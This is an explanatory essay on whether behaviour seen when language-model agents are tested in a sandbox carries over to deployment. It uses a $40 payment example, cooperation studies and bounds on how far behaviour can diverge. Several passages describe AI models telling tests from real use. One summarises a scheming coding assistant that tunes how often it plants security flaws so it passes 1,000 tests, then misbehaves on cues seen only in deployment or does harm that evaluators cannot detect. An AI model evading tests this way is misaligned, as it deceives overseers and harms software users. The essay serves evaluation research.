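# Do sandbox findings about text-only language-model agents carry over to deployment? The indistinguishability argument

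## What a text-only agent sees, in a sandbox and in deployment

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools that can, for example, look up records, run commands or pay bills. A text-only agent receives all its information as text and acts only by producing text, including tool calls. Researchers often study such agents in a sandbox to learn how they will behave, for instance whether they will keep promises or share a scarce resource. A sandbox is an isolated test setting meant to prevent the agent's actions from affecting the outside world. In deployment, the agent works for real users or on real tasks, and its actions can affect people, money or systems.

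Sandbox findings about agents may not hold in deployment, just as laboratory findings about people may not hold outside the lab. According to one argument, text-only agents are the easier case because they learn what their actions did only by reading more text, both in the sandbox and in deployment. Judging that argument requires knowing fairly exactly what reaches the model and what does not.

### How an agent runs

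The model itself only turns text into more text. A second program, the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls the model makes and returns the results to the model. The model's context is all the input text it has when it produces its next output.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the computer and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message for the user. A single user request can take hundreds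 of tool calls. The full sequence of inputs and outputs in one run is the agent's trajectory.

The model's only contact with the world is through text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, its documentation for developers building on Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, and other code carries out the operation. The model sees a description of the tool beforehand and the result afterwards, but never the code that runs in between. For most tools, that code is part of the developer's own application, so the developer can fake the tool by returning invented text. A few tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's servers, which feed the output to the model before the developer sees a response. To fake one of those, a sandbox builder would have to replace it with their own tool.

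Even the agent's knowledge of its own past comes through the harness. Codex sends the whole conversation again with every request, and nothing carries over from one call to the next except what the harness sends. When the conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it, so an action from early in a long job may reach the model only in condensed form. The same goes for the surroundings. Codex's opening prompt states which folders the agent may write to, what network access it has and which directory it is working in. The model can check such statements by calling a tool, but the answer is again text that the harness supplies. (Bolin uses the word "sandbox" for these limits on what a working agent may touch, which is a different thing from a test setting.)

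### A promise of $40

For example, an agent that buys supplies for a small firm has promised to pay the seller, another agent, $40 after delivery. The goods arrive, and the seller sends a message saying so. The buying agent's context now contains the firm's instructions, a description of a payment tool, and the messages exchanged with the seller, including the promise and the delivery notice. The model can write a call to that tool to pay the seller, or it can withhold the money and perhaps send an excuse.

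In deployment, the harness passes the call to a payment service, which moves $40 out of the firm's account and returns the line "Transfer of $40 completed". In the sandbox, the call goes to a stub, a few lines of code that return the same line without moving any money. Based on Anthropic's description of tool use, the model could not distinguish the two cases from the tool alone, because they differ only in code it never receives.

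The model pays or withholds payment before it receives any confirmation. The confirmation can influence what happens next, such as a thank-you message or a second order, but not the choice that produced it. Matching confirmations are therefore not enough to make the sandbox and deployment the same for the model. The text before the choice has to match as well, down to the seller's phrasing and the firm's instructions, and models can often recognise a test from such text.

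### Two sandboxes for studying cooperation

A current example of such a test setting comes from Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*. Five agents, each running on a different small model, live through 30 rounds with a stock of energy. Every token a model generates (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write) costs energy, according to the formula

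$$C = k \cdot T \cdot S^{\alpha}$$

where T is the number of tokens, S the size of the model in billions of parameters, k is 0.015 and α is 0.5. A thousand tokens thus cost a 4-billion-parameter model 30 units and a 9-billion-parameter model 45. In each round an agent does one of three things: it attempts a job, which is an exam question worth 200, 500 or 800 units if the answer is right; it donates energy to another agent; or it idles. An agent that runs out of energy drops out until somebody donates to it. Before choosing, the agents send one another recommendations, which bind nobody.

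The prompt gives each agent the rules, the price of its tokens, its actions in the last ten rounds and their results, and how the other agents are doing. It also includes a one-sentence goal, which is to maximise either the agent's own energy or the total energy of all agents. Hansen and colleagues then measure how long each agent stays active, what it earns and spends, how it divides its actions among jobs, donations and idling, and how often several agents try to take the same job.

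No agent donated under the selfish goal. Under the shared goal, one agent spent 29% of its actions on donations, and the two largest models, which used up their energy fastest, received a total of 59 donations over five runs. Some donors ran out of energy themselves. In a variant where the energy used per token did not depend on model size, no agent dropped out or donated under either goal. The percentages are rough, because there were only five runs per condition and Hansen and colleagues warn that different wording could change behaviour considerably. The difference between no donations and dozens is harder to attribute to chance.

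GovSim, an earlier sandbox, set the pattern of giving agents a shared resource that they can ruin. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river for up to twelve simulated months. In the fishery, the model reads that it is a fisherman named John whose goal is the best long-run income. It also reads that the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, that the fish left at the end of each month double up to that limit, and that each ton earns $1,000. Each agent privately chooses its catch, then the catches become public and the agents talk. From a full lake, the five can take a total of 50 tons a month without shrinking the next month's stock. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Piatti and colleagues recorded how many months the resource survived, how much each agent took, how equal the shares were and how often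 agents took more than the sustainable amount. The best of the fifteen models, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for the full year in 53.3% of runs. Those models are long out of date, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

The fish and dollars in GovSim are only numbers that the harness keeps. Consequences in the Energy Society are slightly more real, because an agent spends energy on tokens that its model actually generates, and the harness stops querying an agent whose energy has run out.

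### The model as stand-in and the model as subject

Piatti and colleagues meant to use GovSim to study how language models cooperate, and also to test theories of human psychology and economic behaviour by using models in place of people.

The second purpose has its own literature. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes the practice: a researcher gives a model a short persona, with details such as age and politics, and takes its reply as that person's likely answer. Collections of these replies are called "silicon samples". Such a study fails if real people would have answered differently. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey that grew out of a Stanford workshop, distinguishes this practice from using social-science methods to assess how AI systems themselves behave, and calls one "a sort of an inverse" of the other.

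Only studies of the model itself, not those that use it as a stand-in for people, help show whether sandbox findings carry over to deployment. If a buying agent withholds the $40 in a test, that is a fact about the agent, whatever a human purchasing clerk would have done, and the same model may later handle the firm's real purchases. How well language models imitate people therefore does not affect the case for transfer, although poor imitation can invalidate a silicon sample.

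A finding about the model as subject is always also a finding about its environment. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, define behaviour as the patterns of action that arise between an agent and its environment. On that definition, a tendency to pay debts belongs to the model together with its instructions, its tools and the seller it is dealing with. According to *AI Behavioral Science*, the goals that researchers infer from a model's choices in economic games likewise apply only to the contexts and prompts that produced those choices, and whether such goals are more stable in AI systems than in people is an empirical question. The survey also cautions that a model's output can vary from one draw to the next, so researchers should report a distribution over many runs rather than a single choice. It adds that a company can change the model behind its interface without notice, so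 the deployed agent may no longer be the one that was tested.

Whether sandbox findings carry over to deployment is a question of external validity, the degree to which a study's findings hold outside its own setting. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for experimental social scientists, uses a standard textbook's definition: "whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes". For the buying agent, the causal relationship might be that an instruction to keep costs down makes it withhold payment more often. This effect can be the same in both settings even if the payment rate differs. Suppose the instruction lowers the rate from 95% to 80% in the sandbox and from 85% to 70% in deployment. The sandbox test then correctly measures the instruction's effect, a drop of 15 percentage points, but overstates how often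 the agent pays. Its results would be reliable for comparing two sets of instructions, but not for deciding whether to extend the firm credit.

Either way, something has to link the sandbox to deployment. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) attributes the usual failure to the inputs, whose distribution can change between evaluation and use. The problem is worse in open-ended conversation, because the next input depends on what users choose to write, on the interface and on the model's own earlier replies. An evaluator can always write down a probability distribution over possible messages from sellers, but that does not show that real sellers will follow it.

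### Three kinds of consequence

Much of the dispute over transfer turns on what it means for an action to have consequences, and the word covers several things.

The agent expects some consequences. Here, "expects" means that text about an action's likely effects, whether in the prompt or in the model's own reasoning, changes what the model writes next. Piatti and colleagues tested this directly in GovSim by adding one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Average survival rose by four months, although the rules and payoffs stayed the same. Similarly, the buying agent may pay because it predicts in its reasoning that an unpaid seller will refuse the next order, and that prediction can affect its choice even in a sandbox where there will be no next order.

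Other consequences return to the agent as text, such as a line confirming the transfer, a new account balance, or an angry message from a seller who is still waiting. The Energy Society shows how much such reports can affect an agent's choices. When Hansen and colleagues removed all record of past rounds from the prompts, hard, risky jobs rose from 38.1% to 56.6% of those the agents attempted under the selfish goal, and from 36.1% to 58.3% under the shared one. Without a record of their failures, the agents kept choosing jobs they were likely to fail. In the original version, the agents' choices depended on the text of the record, and a harness can write that text whether or not anything happened.

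The agent doesn't learn about some other consequences. The seller, $40 short, pays its own supplier late, and the firm's bank charges an overdraft fee a week after the agent's session has closed. These are among an action's side effects, meaning the changes it makes outside the conversation, whether or not anyone later tells the agent. Anthropic's examples of actions with side effects are sending an email and updating a record. Sandboxes are meant to remove such effects, and trials with real money restore some of them. Within a single run, a change that no text reports cannot alter what the model writes next. It may still do so later, if the seller complains or the harness stores a note for the agent's next session. The model's expectation of such a change may also have influenced its choice. A buying agent can hold back a payment to avoid an overdraft fee, or make the payment anyway and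 never learn whether the bank charged one.

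## The case that sandbox findings transfer

If the buying agent reads the same text whether or not $40 leaves the account, it has no basis for acting differently in the two cases. Researchers more often rely on this reasoning than spell it out, but the parts that they do state add up to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's output depends only on its weights (the numbers that training sets), its context and random sampling.
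2. The consequences of the model's actions reach it only as context.
3. A sandbox can supply the same contexts as deployment, with the same probabilities.
4. Therefore, the agent will act the same way in both.

"The same way" has to mean "equally often", because the model only computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it picks a token at random according to those probabilities.

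### Where the parts come from

The first premise is close to a definition. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a text agent as a function that takes the first observation and the record of all earlier reasoning, actions and observations, and returns the next piece of reasoning and the next action. The function has no input for whether the observations came from a real or a simulated environment. The idea is older than language models. *Embedded and Simulated Agents*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes running the same controller either in the real world or with a program that takes in its commands and returns made-up perceptions. Engineers often use such a simulation to debug a controller before they deploy it.

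For the second premise, *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), a survey, states that agents in text-based environments "exist in the text world". The way Qwen3 models read tool use supports this. cameronrwolfe explains in *Agent Evaluation* that these models read tool definitions, tool calls and tool responses in one stream of tokens, with tags marking where each begins and ends. A bank's reply and a stub's reply therefore appear between the same tags.

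Some experiments depend on this premise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tests whether a model gambles differently when more is at stake. The model chooses between a gamble and a sure amount, both in tokens that serve as a currency. The prompt explains in a few sentences what the model's final token count will determine: extra GPU cores for the recipient, stronger steering of the recipient towards helpful behaviour, or, if the recipient is human, $10 per token. If the second premise is right, real stakes could affect the model's choice only through such text.

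Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) give the third premise some support in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, where they write that researchers can use AI agents to simulate "any scenario expressed in natural language". But their aim is to learn about people, and they expressly set aside the study of the models' own behaviour. Their claim is a reason to think that text sandboxes can represent many scenarios, but not that they match any particular deployment. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (2023) goes further and describes the sandbox as a place where ideas "can be tested and adapted to real-world applications", but it doesn't argue for this.

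Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) come closest to making the whole argument in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. They write that all evaluation relies on the assumption that "the behaviour observed during testing is informative about the AI's impact when deployed". They expect this assumption to fail for advanced systems that recognise tests and plan around them, but they also analyse the favourable case, in which the AI cannot tell testing from deployment. A company can achieve this by making its tests fully realistic or by restricting what the AI encounters in deployment until it matches the tests. For example, a firm that lets its buying agent deal only with sellers who fill in a standard form makes deployment much easier to copy in a test.

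### How far behaviour can differ when the text differs a little

No sandbox will match deployment exactly, so the argument is of little use unless small differences in the text lead to only small differences in behaviour. One can prove that they do, given a suitable measure of difference.

The measure is total variation distance, which the University of Toronto's *Worksheet* on couplings defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that don't overlap. An event here is any set of contexts, such as those in which the seller's message contains a spelling mistake. If 30% of real contexts and 10% of sandbox contexts contain such a mistake, the distance is at least 0.2.

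If the distance between the sandbox and deployment contexts is d, the probability of any behaviour, such as paying the $40, differs between the two settings by at most d.

The proof pairs sandbox runs with deployment runs. According to the University of Washington's *Lecture 3*, also on couplings, draws from two distributions can be paired so that the members of a pair differ with probability exactly equal to the total variation distance. Every sandbox run can therefore be paired with a deployment run so that the model reads identical text in a share 1 − d of the pairs. Suppose both members of each pair also use the same random numbers for sampling. Where the text is identical, the weights, the context and the random numbers all match, so by the first premise the output matches too, and either both agents pay or neither does. One agent can pay while the other doesn't only in the remaining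 share d of the pairs, so the two payment rates differ by at most d. The pairing is hypothetical and doesn't change either setting's payment rate, because each member of a pair is still an ordinary run in its own setting.

In symbols, let h be a context, let S and D stand for sandbox and deployment, and let π(B | h) be the probability that the model shows behaviour B after reading h. Then

$$P_S(B) - P_D(B) = \sum_h \left[P_S(h) - P_D(h)\right]\,\pi(B \mid h)$$

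Every π(B | h) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when π(B | h) is 1 for every context that is more common in the sandbox and 0 for all others. The sum then equals d. When d is 0, the two settings are indistinguishable and the behaviour is equally frequent in both.

The proof holds whatever the model's reasons for acting, so it covers both an agent that pays out of habit and one that schemes. It still allows a scheming agent to behave somewhat differently in deployment, and Kovařík and colleagues describe one that would. Suppose an AI with harmful aims sometimes sees a clue that could appear only in deployment. If the clue is common enough, the AI does best by misbehaving whenever it appears and behaving well otherwise. It then passes every test, however many the company runs. If the clue turns up in 4% of real purchases and the settings are otherwise identical, d is 0.04, and a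 buying agent of this type pays in 100% of sandbox runs and 96% of real ones, which is the largest gap the bound allows.

### Many steps

In a longer job, each tool reply depends on what the agent did before, so one wrong reply can change the rest of the run. We can handle this by comparing the two settings one reply at a time. Suppose that, after any history, the probabilities of the next piece of text differ between sandbox and deployment by a total variation distance of at most e.

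The pairing works as before. As long as two paired runs have the same history, the agent does the same thing in both, and the next piece of text is the same with probability at least 1 − e. After T pieces of text, the runs are still identical with probability at least (1 − e)<sup>T</sup>. Assuming that they began with the same prompt, this gives

$$d \le 1 - (1 - e)^T$$

If the opening prompts already differ by a distance d₀, the right-hand side becomes 1 − (1 − d₀)(1 − e)<sup>T</sup>.

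Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove this result for one policy (a rule for choosing actions) in two environments. Their ε is twice the e used here because they add the differences in probability without halving the total. They assume that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A text agent meets this assumption if its whole history counts as the state.

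With e = 0.01, the settings assign nearly the same probabilities to each reply, and after 30 replies the behaviour can differ by at most 0.26. But Codex can make hundreds of tool calls per request, and over that distance the guarantee fades. These are the largest possible gaps:

| Replies (T) | e = 0.01 | e = 0.001 | e = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
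| 300 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

To keep the limit below 0.05 over 300 replies, e has to stay below about 0.00017.

A cruder method adds e for every step. It gives 0.30 for 30 replies, which is close, but 3 for 300 replies, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities. Lobel and Parr trace the problem to double counting, since runs that have already diverged cannot diverge again. Their own bound cannot be tightened, which they show with two simple environments. In one, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever, while in the other it has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a worthless state. For the buying agent, the second environment could be a real payment service that answers 1% of calls with an "account locked" notice, which the stub never sends. If the agent gives up on paying once it has seen that notice, 26% of deployed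 runs with 30 calls will end without payment as a result. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvement has to come from how researchers train simulators, because a better analysis will not shrink the gap.

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) gives an early example of the same arithmetic. A simulator with an average accuracy of 59.9% per step has a 0.599<sup>10</sup> chance, or less than 1%, of getting ten steps in a row right. Newer simulators do far better per step, at least in simple worlds, but their errors compound in the same way.

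All of these figures are upper bounds, and the actual gap could be zero even where the bound is 0.95. Many agents, for example, would respond to a locked account by trying again or asking a person for help, and then pay. A bound of 0.95 means only that, in a run of 300 calls with that much mismatch per call, the similarity of the text alone is not enough to infer transfer.

### The $40 payment again

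Suppose the buying agent pays the seller in 950 of 1,000 sandbox runs, and everything it reads before choosing has a total variation distance of 0.04 from what it would read in deployment. Then the deployed agent pays between 91% and 99% of the time, give or take about 1.4 percentage points of sampling error.

Now suppose the agent compares catalogues, asks for quotes, haggles and tracks the delivery, so that the purchase takes 30 exchanges before payment is due. If each reply differs by at most 0.01, the guaranteed range for the payment rate widens to between 69% and 100%. For a firm that makes 1,000 such purchases, the sandbox rate implies $2,000 in broken promises to pay, but the bound allows up to $12,400. With 300 exchanges, the bound allows almost any payment rate.

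A measured difference between two sets of instructions can be off by up to 2d, twice the possible error in a single rate, because the two rates can each shift by d in opposite directions in deployment. If an instruction to keep costs down lowers the payment rate by 15 points in the sandbox and d = 0.04, the true effect could be anywhere from 7 to 23 points. It will be closer to 15 if the mismatch moves both rates the same way, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

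It is also hard to find d, because nobody can list all the contexts that an agent might meet and compare their probabilities. Showing that d is large is much easier than showing that it is small. For example, if a phrase occurs in 60% of test transcripts and 10% of real ones, d is at least 0.5.

### Differences that do not matter to the agent

Total variation distance is a very strict standard. If every sandbox invoice is dated 2025 and every real one is dated 2026, no sandbox context occurs in deployment. The distance is then 1, and the bound allows any difference in behaviour, even though the agent may pay invoices equally often in both settings. Indistinguishability is sufficient for transfer but not necessary, because findings also transfer when the agent ignores whatever distinguishes the two settings.

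To disregard differences that don't affect payment, one can group together all contexts in which the agent is equally likely to pay, then measure the distance between sandbox and deployment by the differences in how often each group occurs. The proof still holds because only the probability of paying enters the sum. If the year on the invoice doesn't affect payment, for example, it no longer adds to the distance. But this method requires knowing what the agent ignores, which is part of the behaviour the sandbox was supposed to reveal.

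The evidence on whether models ignore stakes is mixed. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that removed the payment scheme from the prompts of an economic choice task. Each model received a score for how consistent its choices were with maximising some goal, where 1 means fully consistent. GPT's score for choices involving risk fell by 0.004, which is negligible for most purposes. But in the same series of tests, multiplying the stakes made Qwen's choices substantially less consistent.

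*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found a much larger effect. Changing only the units of the payoffs in cooperation games, with no consequence for anyone, shifted the rate of cooperation by up to 0.636 in one model, Grok. The five models moved in different and often opposite directions, so researchers could not apply a general correction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even word order and commas can affect a model's answers, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) calls generalisation across prompts "surprisingly limited".

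This sensitivity confirms that text drives behaviour, as the first two premises imply. But it also weakens the argument for transfer, because a sandbox builder cannot dismiss a difference just because it looks trivial to a person. A researcher can address this by varying the difference inside the sandbox, for example by running the same purchase with both dates, or with payoffs in dollars and in cents, and checking whether the payment rate changes. This takes little effort, but it only covers the differences that somebody has thought of.

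### The same channel can carry different text

The second premise is about how an agent learns about the world, and the third is about what text it receives. The second premise, however strong, does not establish the third, because an agent that learns of consequences only through text could still receive different text in a sandbox than in deployment.

*Trilemma* (2026) studied how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing their task. Some agents concluded that their environment was simulated, mostly because they noticed that the clock moved forward with each tool call. One wrote in its reasoning, "Time advances very slowly between calls". The timestamps reached the model as text, just as real ones would, and their content exposed the simulation.

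Faked tools run into a related difficulty. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses one language model to write the replies that real tools would give and a second to grade them. According to the grading instructions, the simulator has no access to the real environment's state, so the grader checks session-specific data only for valid format and reasonable content. A plausible invented bank balance may still be enough for transfer, because the sandbox needs to show balances with the same probabilities as real ones, not the firm's actual balance. But the simulator also has to keep track of what it has invented, so that a $40 payment lowers the balance by $40 and the balance is still lower ten calls later.

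The sandbox also has to keep track of facts the agent has not yet read about. Li and colleagues point out that the true state of a text environment is richer than its description. For example, a closed drawer may contain something that no text has mentioned. Such hidden facts don't violate the second premise, because they affect the agent only once they appear in text, but they make the third premise harder to satisfy. If the delivered goods are faulty, the agent may find out only when a colleague opens the box and reports the fault, and a sandbox where goods are never faulty will never produce that message.

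Builders of simulated tools are fairly open about such gaps. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated tools do not capture the full variability of outside services, user behaviour, authorisation systems, network conditions or tools with side effects. *EnvSimBench* (2026) measures how well a model reproduces an environment when given its rules, and cautions that environments with implicit rules need separate validation. A bank's fraud checks are implicit rules because the bank does not publish them, yet they determine some of a payment tool's replies.

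### The same behaviour can do different harm

Even if sandbox findings transferred perfectly, they would describe only the agent's behavior, not its effects. If the buying agent withholds payment 5% of the time in both settings, nobody loses money in the sandbox, but in 1,000 real purchases about 50 sellers lose $40 each. Estimating harm therefore requires combining the sandbox rate with separate knowledge of what each action does in the world and how often the agent will have the chance to take it.

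Kovařík and colleagues work through a case in which the rates match exactly and harm still occurs. A company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and, if no test exposes it, uses it 10,000 times. The assistant secretly wants to plant security flaws. It gains one point for each flaw that it plants after deployment and nothing otherwise. Because it cannot tell tests from real use, it has to settle on a single probability p of planting a flaw, and it picks the p that maximises

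$$(1-p)^{1000} \cdot 10{,}000\,p$$

The first factor is the assistant's chance of passing every test, and the second is the expected number of flaws it plants if it passes. The assistant's best choice is p = 1/1,001, which gives it a 37% chance of passing every test. If it passes, it plants about ten flaws on average.

Kovařík and colleagues regard this as the optimistic scenario, with some reason, since the tests catch the assistant 63% of the time and the threat of being caught keeps it to one flaw in a thousand tasks. Still, ten flaws in important software could do great damage, and the test record would show no flaws.

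The calculation also assumes that the company notices every flaw. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option for the assistant, which they call "pretend": doing whatever harm it can without risk of detection. To the evaluator, this looks the same as compliance. A buying agent might pay every seller on time but choose sellers who overcharge. A sandbox that counts only on-time payments would give it a perfect score. That score would carry over to deployment, but so would the overpaying.

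### What has to stay the same about the agent

The first premise is hard to dispute for a single call to a single model. Applying it to a study and a later deployment requires that both involve the same agent, not just a model of the same name. The weights, sampling settings, system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) and harness must all match. The weights and sampling settings determine how the agent turns a context into an output, while the system prompt and harness determine what the context contains.

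A mismatch in any of them may be harmless. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* reports that varying the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, between 0 and 1 had no significant effect on the consistency of choices. Other mismatches matter a great deal. In the Energy Society, removing the record of past rounds was enough to make the agents' choices riskier, and a firm could remove some of that record by switching to a harness that keeps less history.

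Training after the study is the most serious break, because it replaces the weights. The bounds above assume one agent in two settings and do not apply to two different agents. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a widely used method for training agents in small steps, has a proof that fills part of the gap. It pairs an old and a new version of an agent by giving them the same random seed. If the two choose differently with probability at most α in any given situation, they will have made identical choices through t steps with probability at least (1 − α)<sup>t</sup>. Combining this with the mismatch between settings gives a limit of

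$$1 - \left[(1-e)(1-\alpha)\right]^T$$

With both e and α at 0.01, the possible gap after 30 steps rises from 0.26 to 0.45. In practice, α is rarely known. An update meant to improve an agent's coding may leave its payment behavior unchanged or change it completely. If the developer trained on the failures that the study found, the training was intended to change that behavior.

This problem especially affects published findings, because models change faster than journals publish. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a review of work from January 2022 to June 2025, found that many of the studies had tested GPT-3.5 or Codex models, and warns that their results may not hold for newer versions. *From Prompts to Constructs* points out that findings also don't automatically transfer from one developer's model to another's, because differences in architecture and training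 can make outwardly similar systems behave differently. The practical answer is to keep the sandbox and rerun it on each new version. For the $40 promise, the firm would run another thousand simulated purchases before relying on the old payment rate.

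## Comparison with laboratory studies of people

If the argument for transfer is right, findings about text-only agents may carry over to deployment better than laboratory findings about people carry over to ordinary life, though both could carry over poorly. Economists and psychologists have debated for decades how well the findings about people carry over, and their work provides a basis for comparison.

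### Why people may act differently outside the laboratory

The best-known criticism is Levitt and List's *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (2007). The paper focuses on games that measure how much money people will give up for fairness or to benefit someone else. In the dictator game, for example, one player splits a sum with a stranger, who has no say. More than 60% of players usually give something, and the average gift is about 20% of the sum.

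Levitt and List describe a person's choice with a simple formula:

$$U_i(a, v, n, s) = M_i(a, v, n, s) + W_i(a, v)$$

A person's satisfaction from an action has two parts. One comes from the action's effect on the person's own wealth, which depends on the stakes. The other is the action's moral cost or benefit, which depends on the stakes, the social norms against the action, and how closely others are watching. If a laboratory has more scrutiny and lower stakes than the market it is supposed to represent, people will usually look more generous in the laboratory than they are in the market.

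List's experiment with sports-card dealers shows how large the difference can be. In the laboratory, buyers offered various prices and the dealers then chose which card to hand over. Dealers who were offered more gave better cards, although no rule obliged them to. List then sent buyers to a card show to make similar offers to dealers who did not know they were being studied. There, paying more hardly improved the card unless the buyer could have it graded and might come back.

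Anonymity had a similar effect in a dictator game with $10. When the experimenter could see how much each player gave, 46% of players gave at least $3, but only 16% did when the experimenter could not. Levitt and List note that two other studies cast doubt on this result.

Besides scrutiny, they are concerned that players bring a context the experimenter doesn't control. The Orma, a people in Kenya, recognised a game about contributing to a common pot as a *harambee*, a village collection for a road or school, and gave generously. Stakes can matter too. Raising the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20%, although another study found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40. People also choose whether to take part. Some card dealers turned down List's invitation to the laboratory and later took part in the field version without knowing it. They treated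 buyers less generously than the dealers who had accepted, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant.

Laboratories also restrict what people can do and for how long. Players in dictator games gave little when the rules also let them take money from the other player. In a real job, workers who received an unexpected raise worked harder for only the first few hours, so a one-hour experiment would have found the extra effort but missed its disappearance.

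Levitt and List don't claim that laboratories always exaggerate generosity, since people may behave even better in front of their children or on television. They apply the same caution to field studies, because what holds for card dealers may not hold in other markets.

### How often laboratory findings hold up

Colin Camerer answered them in 2011 with *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics*. According to Kremer's *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), one of Camerer's main arguments is that laboratory findings often generalise well. More precisely, Camerer concluded that there was no replicated evidence of findings failing to generalise when researchers had deliberately matched the laboratory closely to the field.

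The argument for transfer from sandbox to deployment also requires a close match, so comparing a carefully matched sandbox with a generic student experiment would unfairly favour agents. The right comparison is with carefully matched human experiments, whose results, on Camerer's reading, carry over to the field rather well.

Al-Ubaydli and List are more cautious in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, which includes a response to Camerer. They conclude that economists need more field experiments connecting the laboratory to the settings of interest before they can make strong claims about the question.

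Psychologists have more comparisons to draw on. The Association for Psychological Science (2012) describes a 1999 study in which Craig Anderson and colleagues compared laboratory and field research on 38 topics and found a lot of agreement. Gregory Mitchell later repeated this with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. He found that laboratory results about work and organisations held up best in the field, while those from social psychology were the most likely to change direction. Research on cooperation and promises is closer to social psychology than to the study of work and organisations, so its laboratory results probably carry over less well than the overall agreement suggests.

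### What real payment changes for people

Experimental economists usually pay their subjects according to their choices, on the theory that people are more generous when the money isn't real. *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025) tested this online with 1,195 people in the UK, who each decided how to split £1 with an anonymous stranger. The study paid everyone in one group, one person in ten in another, and nobody in the third. All three groups gave about 42% on average. The unpaid group's choices clustered more tightly around an even split, though, and slightly fewer of its members gave everything away.

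With £5 to split and 308 new participants, payment made a clear difference:

| Payment | Average share given |
|---|---|
| Everyone paid | 31.4% |
| One in ten paid | 42.4% |
| Nobody paid | 41.1% |

From the £1 experiment alone, a reader could have concluded that payment doesn't matter. Brañas-Garza and colleagues think £1 was too little for people to care about. The two experiments differed in more than the amount, since they took place four years apart and only the first put other tasks before the game. But the gap of almost 10 percentage points at £5 doesn't depend on comparing them, because the £5 experiment assigned payment at random.

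A third study, with 299 participants, suggests that many people don't fully believe such instructions. Nobody played for money, but participants who read that payments were "hypothetical" put the chance of real money at 30% on average, and fewer than a third of them ruled it out. Among those told explicitly that the money was not real, the average was 10%. This group gave £2.03 of the £5, compared with £1.64 in the "hypothetical" group, which fits the idea that people give more when they are surer that it costs them nothing. The results for a third group, who were asked to imagine the decision, fit less well. They put the chance of real money highest, at 40%, but gave £1.82, more than the "hypothetical" group.

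In all these experiments, people made their decisions before receiving any payment. At that point, the groups differed only in what they had read and what they believed about it. Payment therefore influenced people through their expectations, just as a description of stakes can influence an agent. In this respect, a person splitting £5 on a website is more like a text-only agent than the argument for transfer implies. However, the person also remembers whether such websites have paid before and has a use for the money.

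### Averages, effects and missing differences

Even a correct finding that payment leaves average behaviour unchanged would not settle whether experiments need it. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, distinguishes between experiments that measure how people behave and experiments that measure what changes their behaviour. For the second kind, what matters is whether payment alters the effect of the change. In his model, the outcome Y depends on a treatment D, which is 1 for those who receive it and 0 for everyone else, and on S, which is 1 if the stakes are hypothetical and 0 if they are real:

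$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 (D \times S) + \mu$$

Here μ is everything else that affects the outcome. The treatment's effect is β₁ with real stakes and β₁ + β₃ with hypothetical ones, so hypothetical stakes distort it by β₃. Most studies of payment instead measure how much the average outcome shifts when stakes are hypothetical, which is β₂ plus β₃ times the share of people who receive the treatment. That shift can be zero even when β₃ is large.

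Suppose the treatment is an instruction telling the buying agent to keep costs down, and it lowers the payment rate from 95% to 80% when the stakes are hypothetical, but only from 90% to 85% when they are real. If half the runs include the instruction, the average payment rate is 87.5% in both cases. Comparing these averages would show no difference between real and hypothetical stakes, although the instruction has three times the effect when the stakes are hypothetical.

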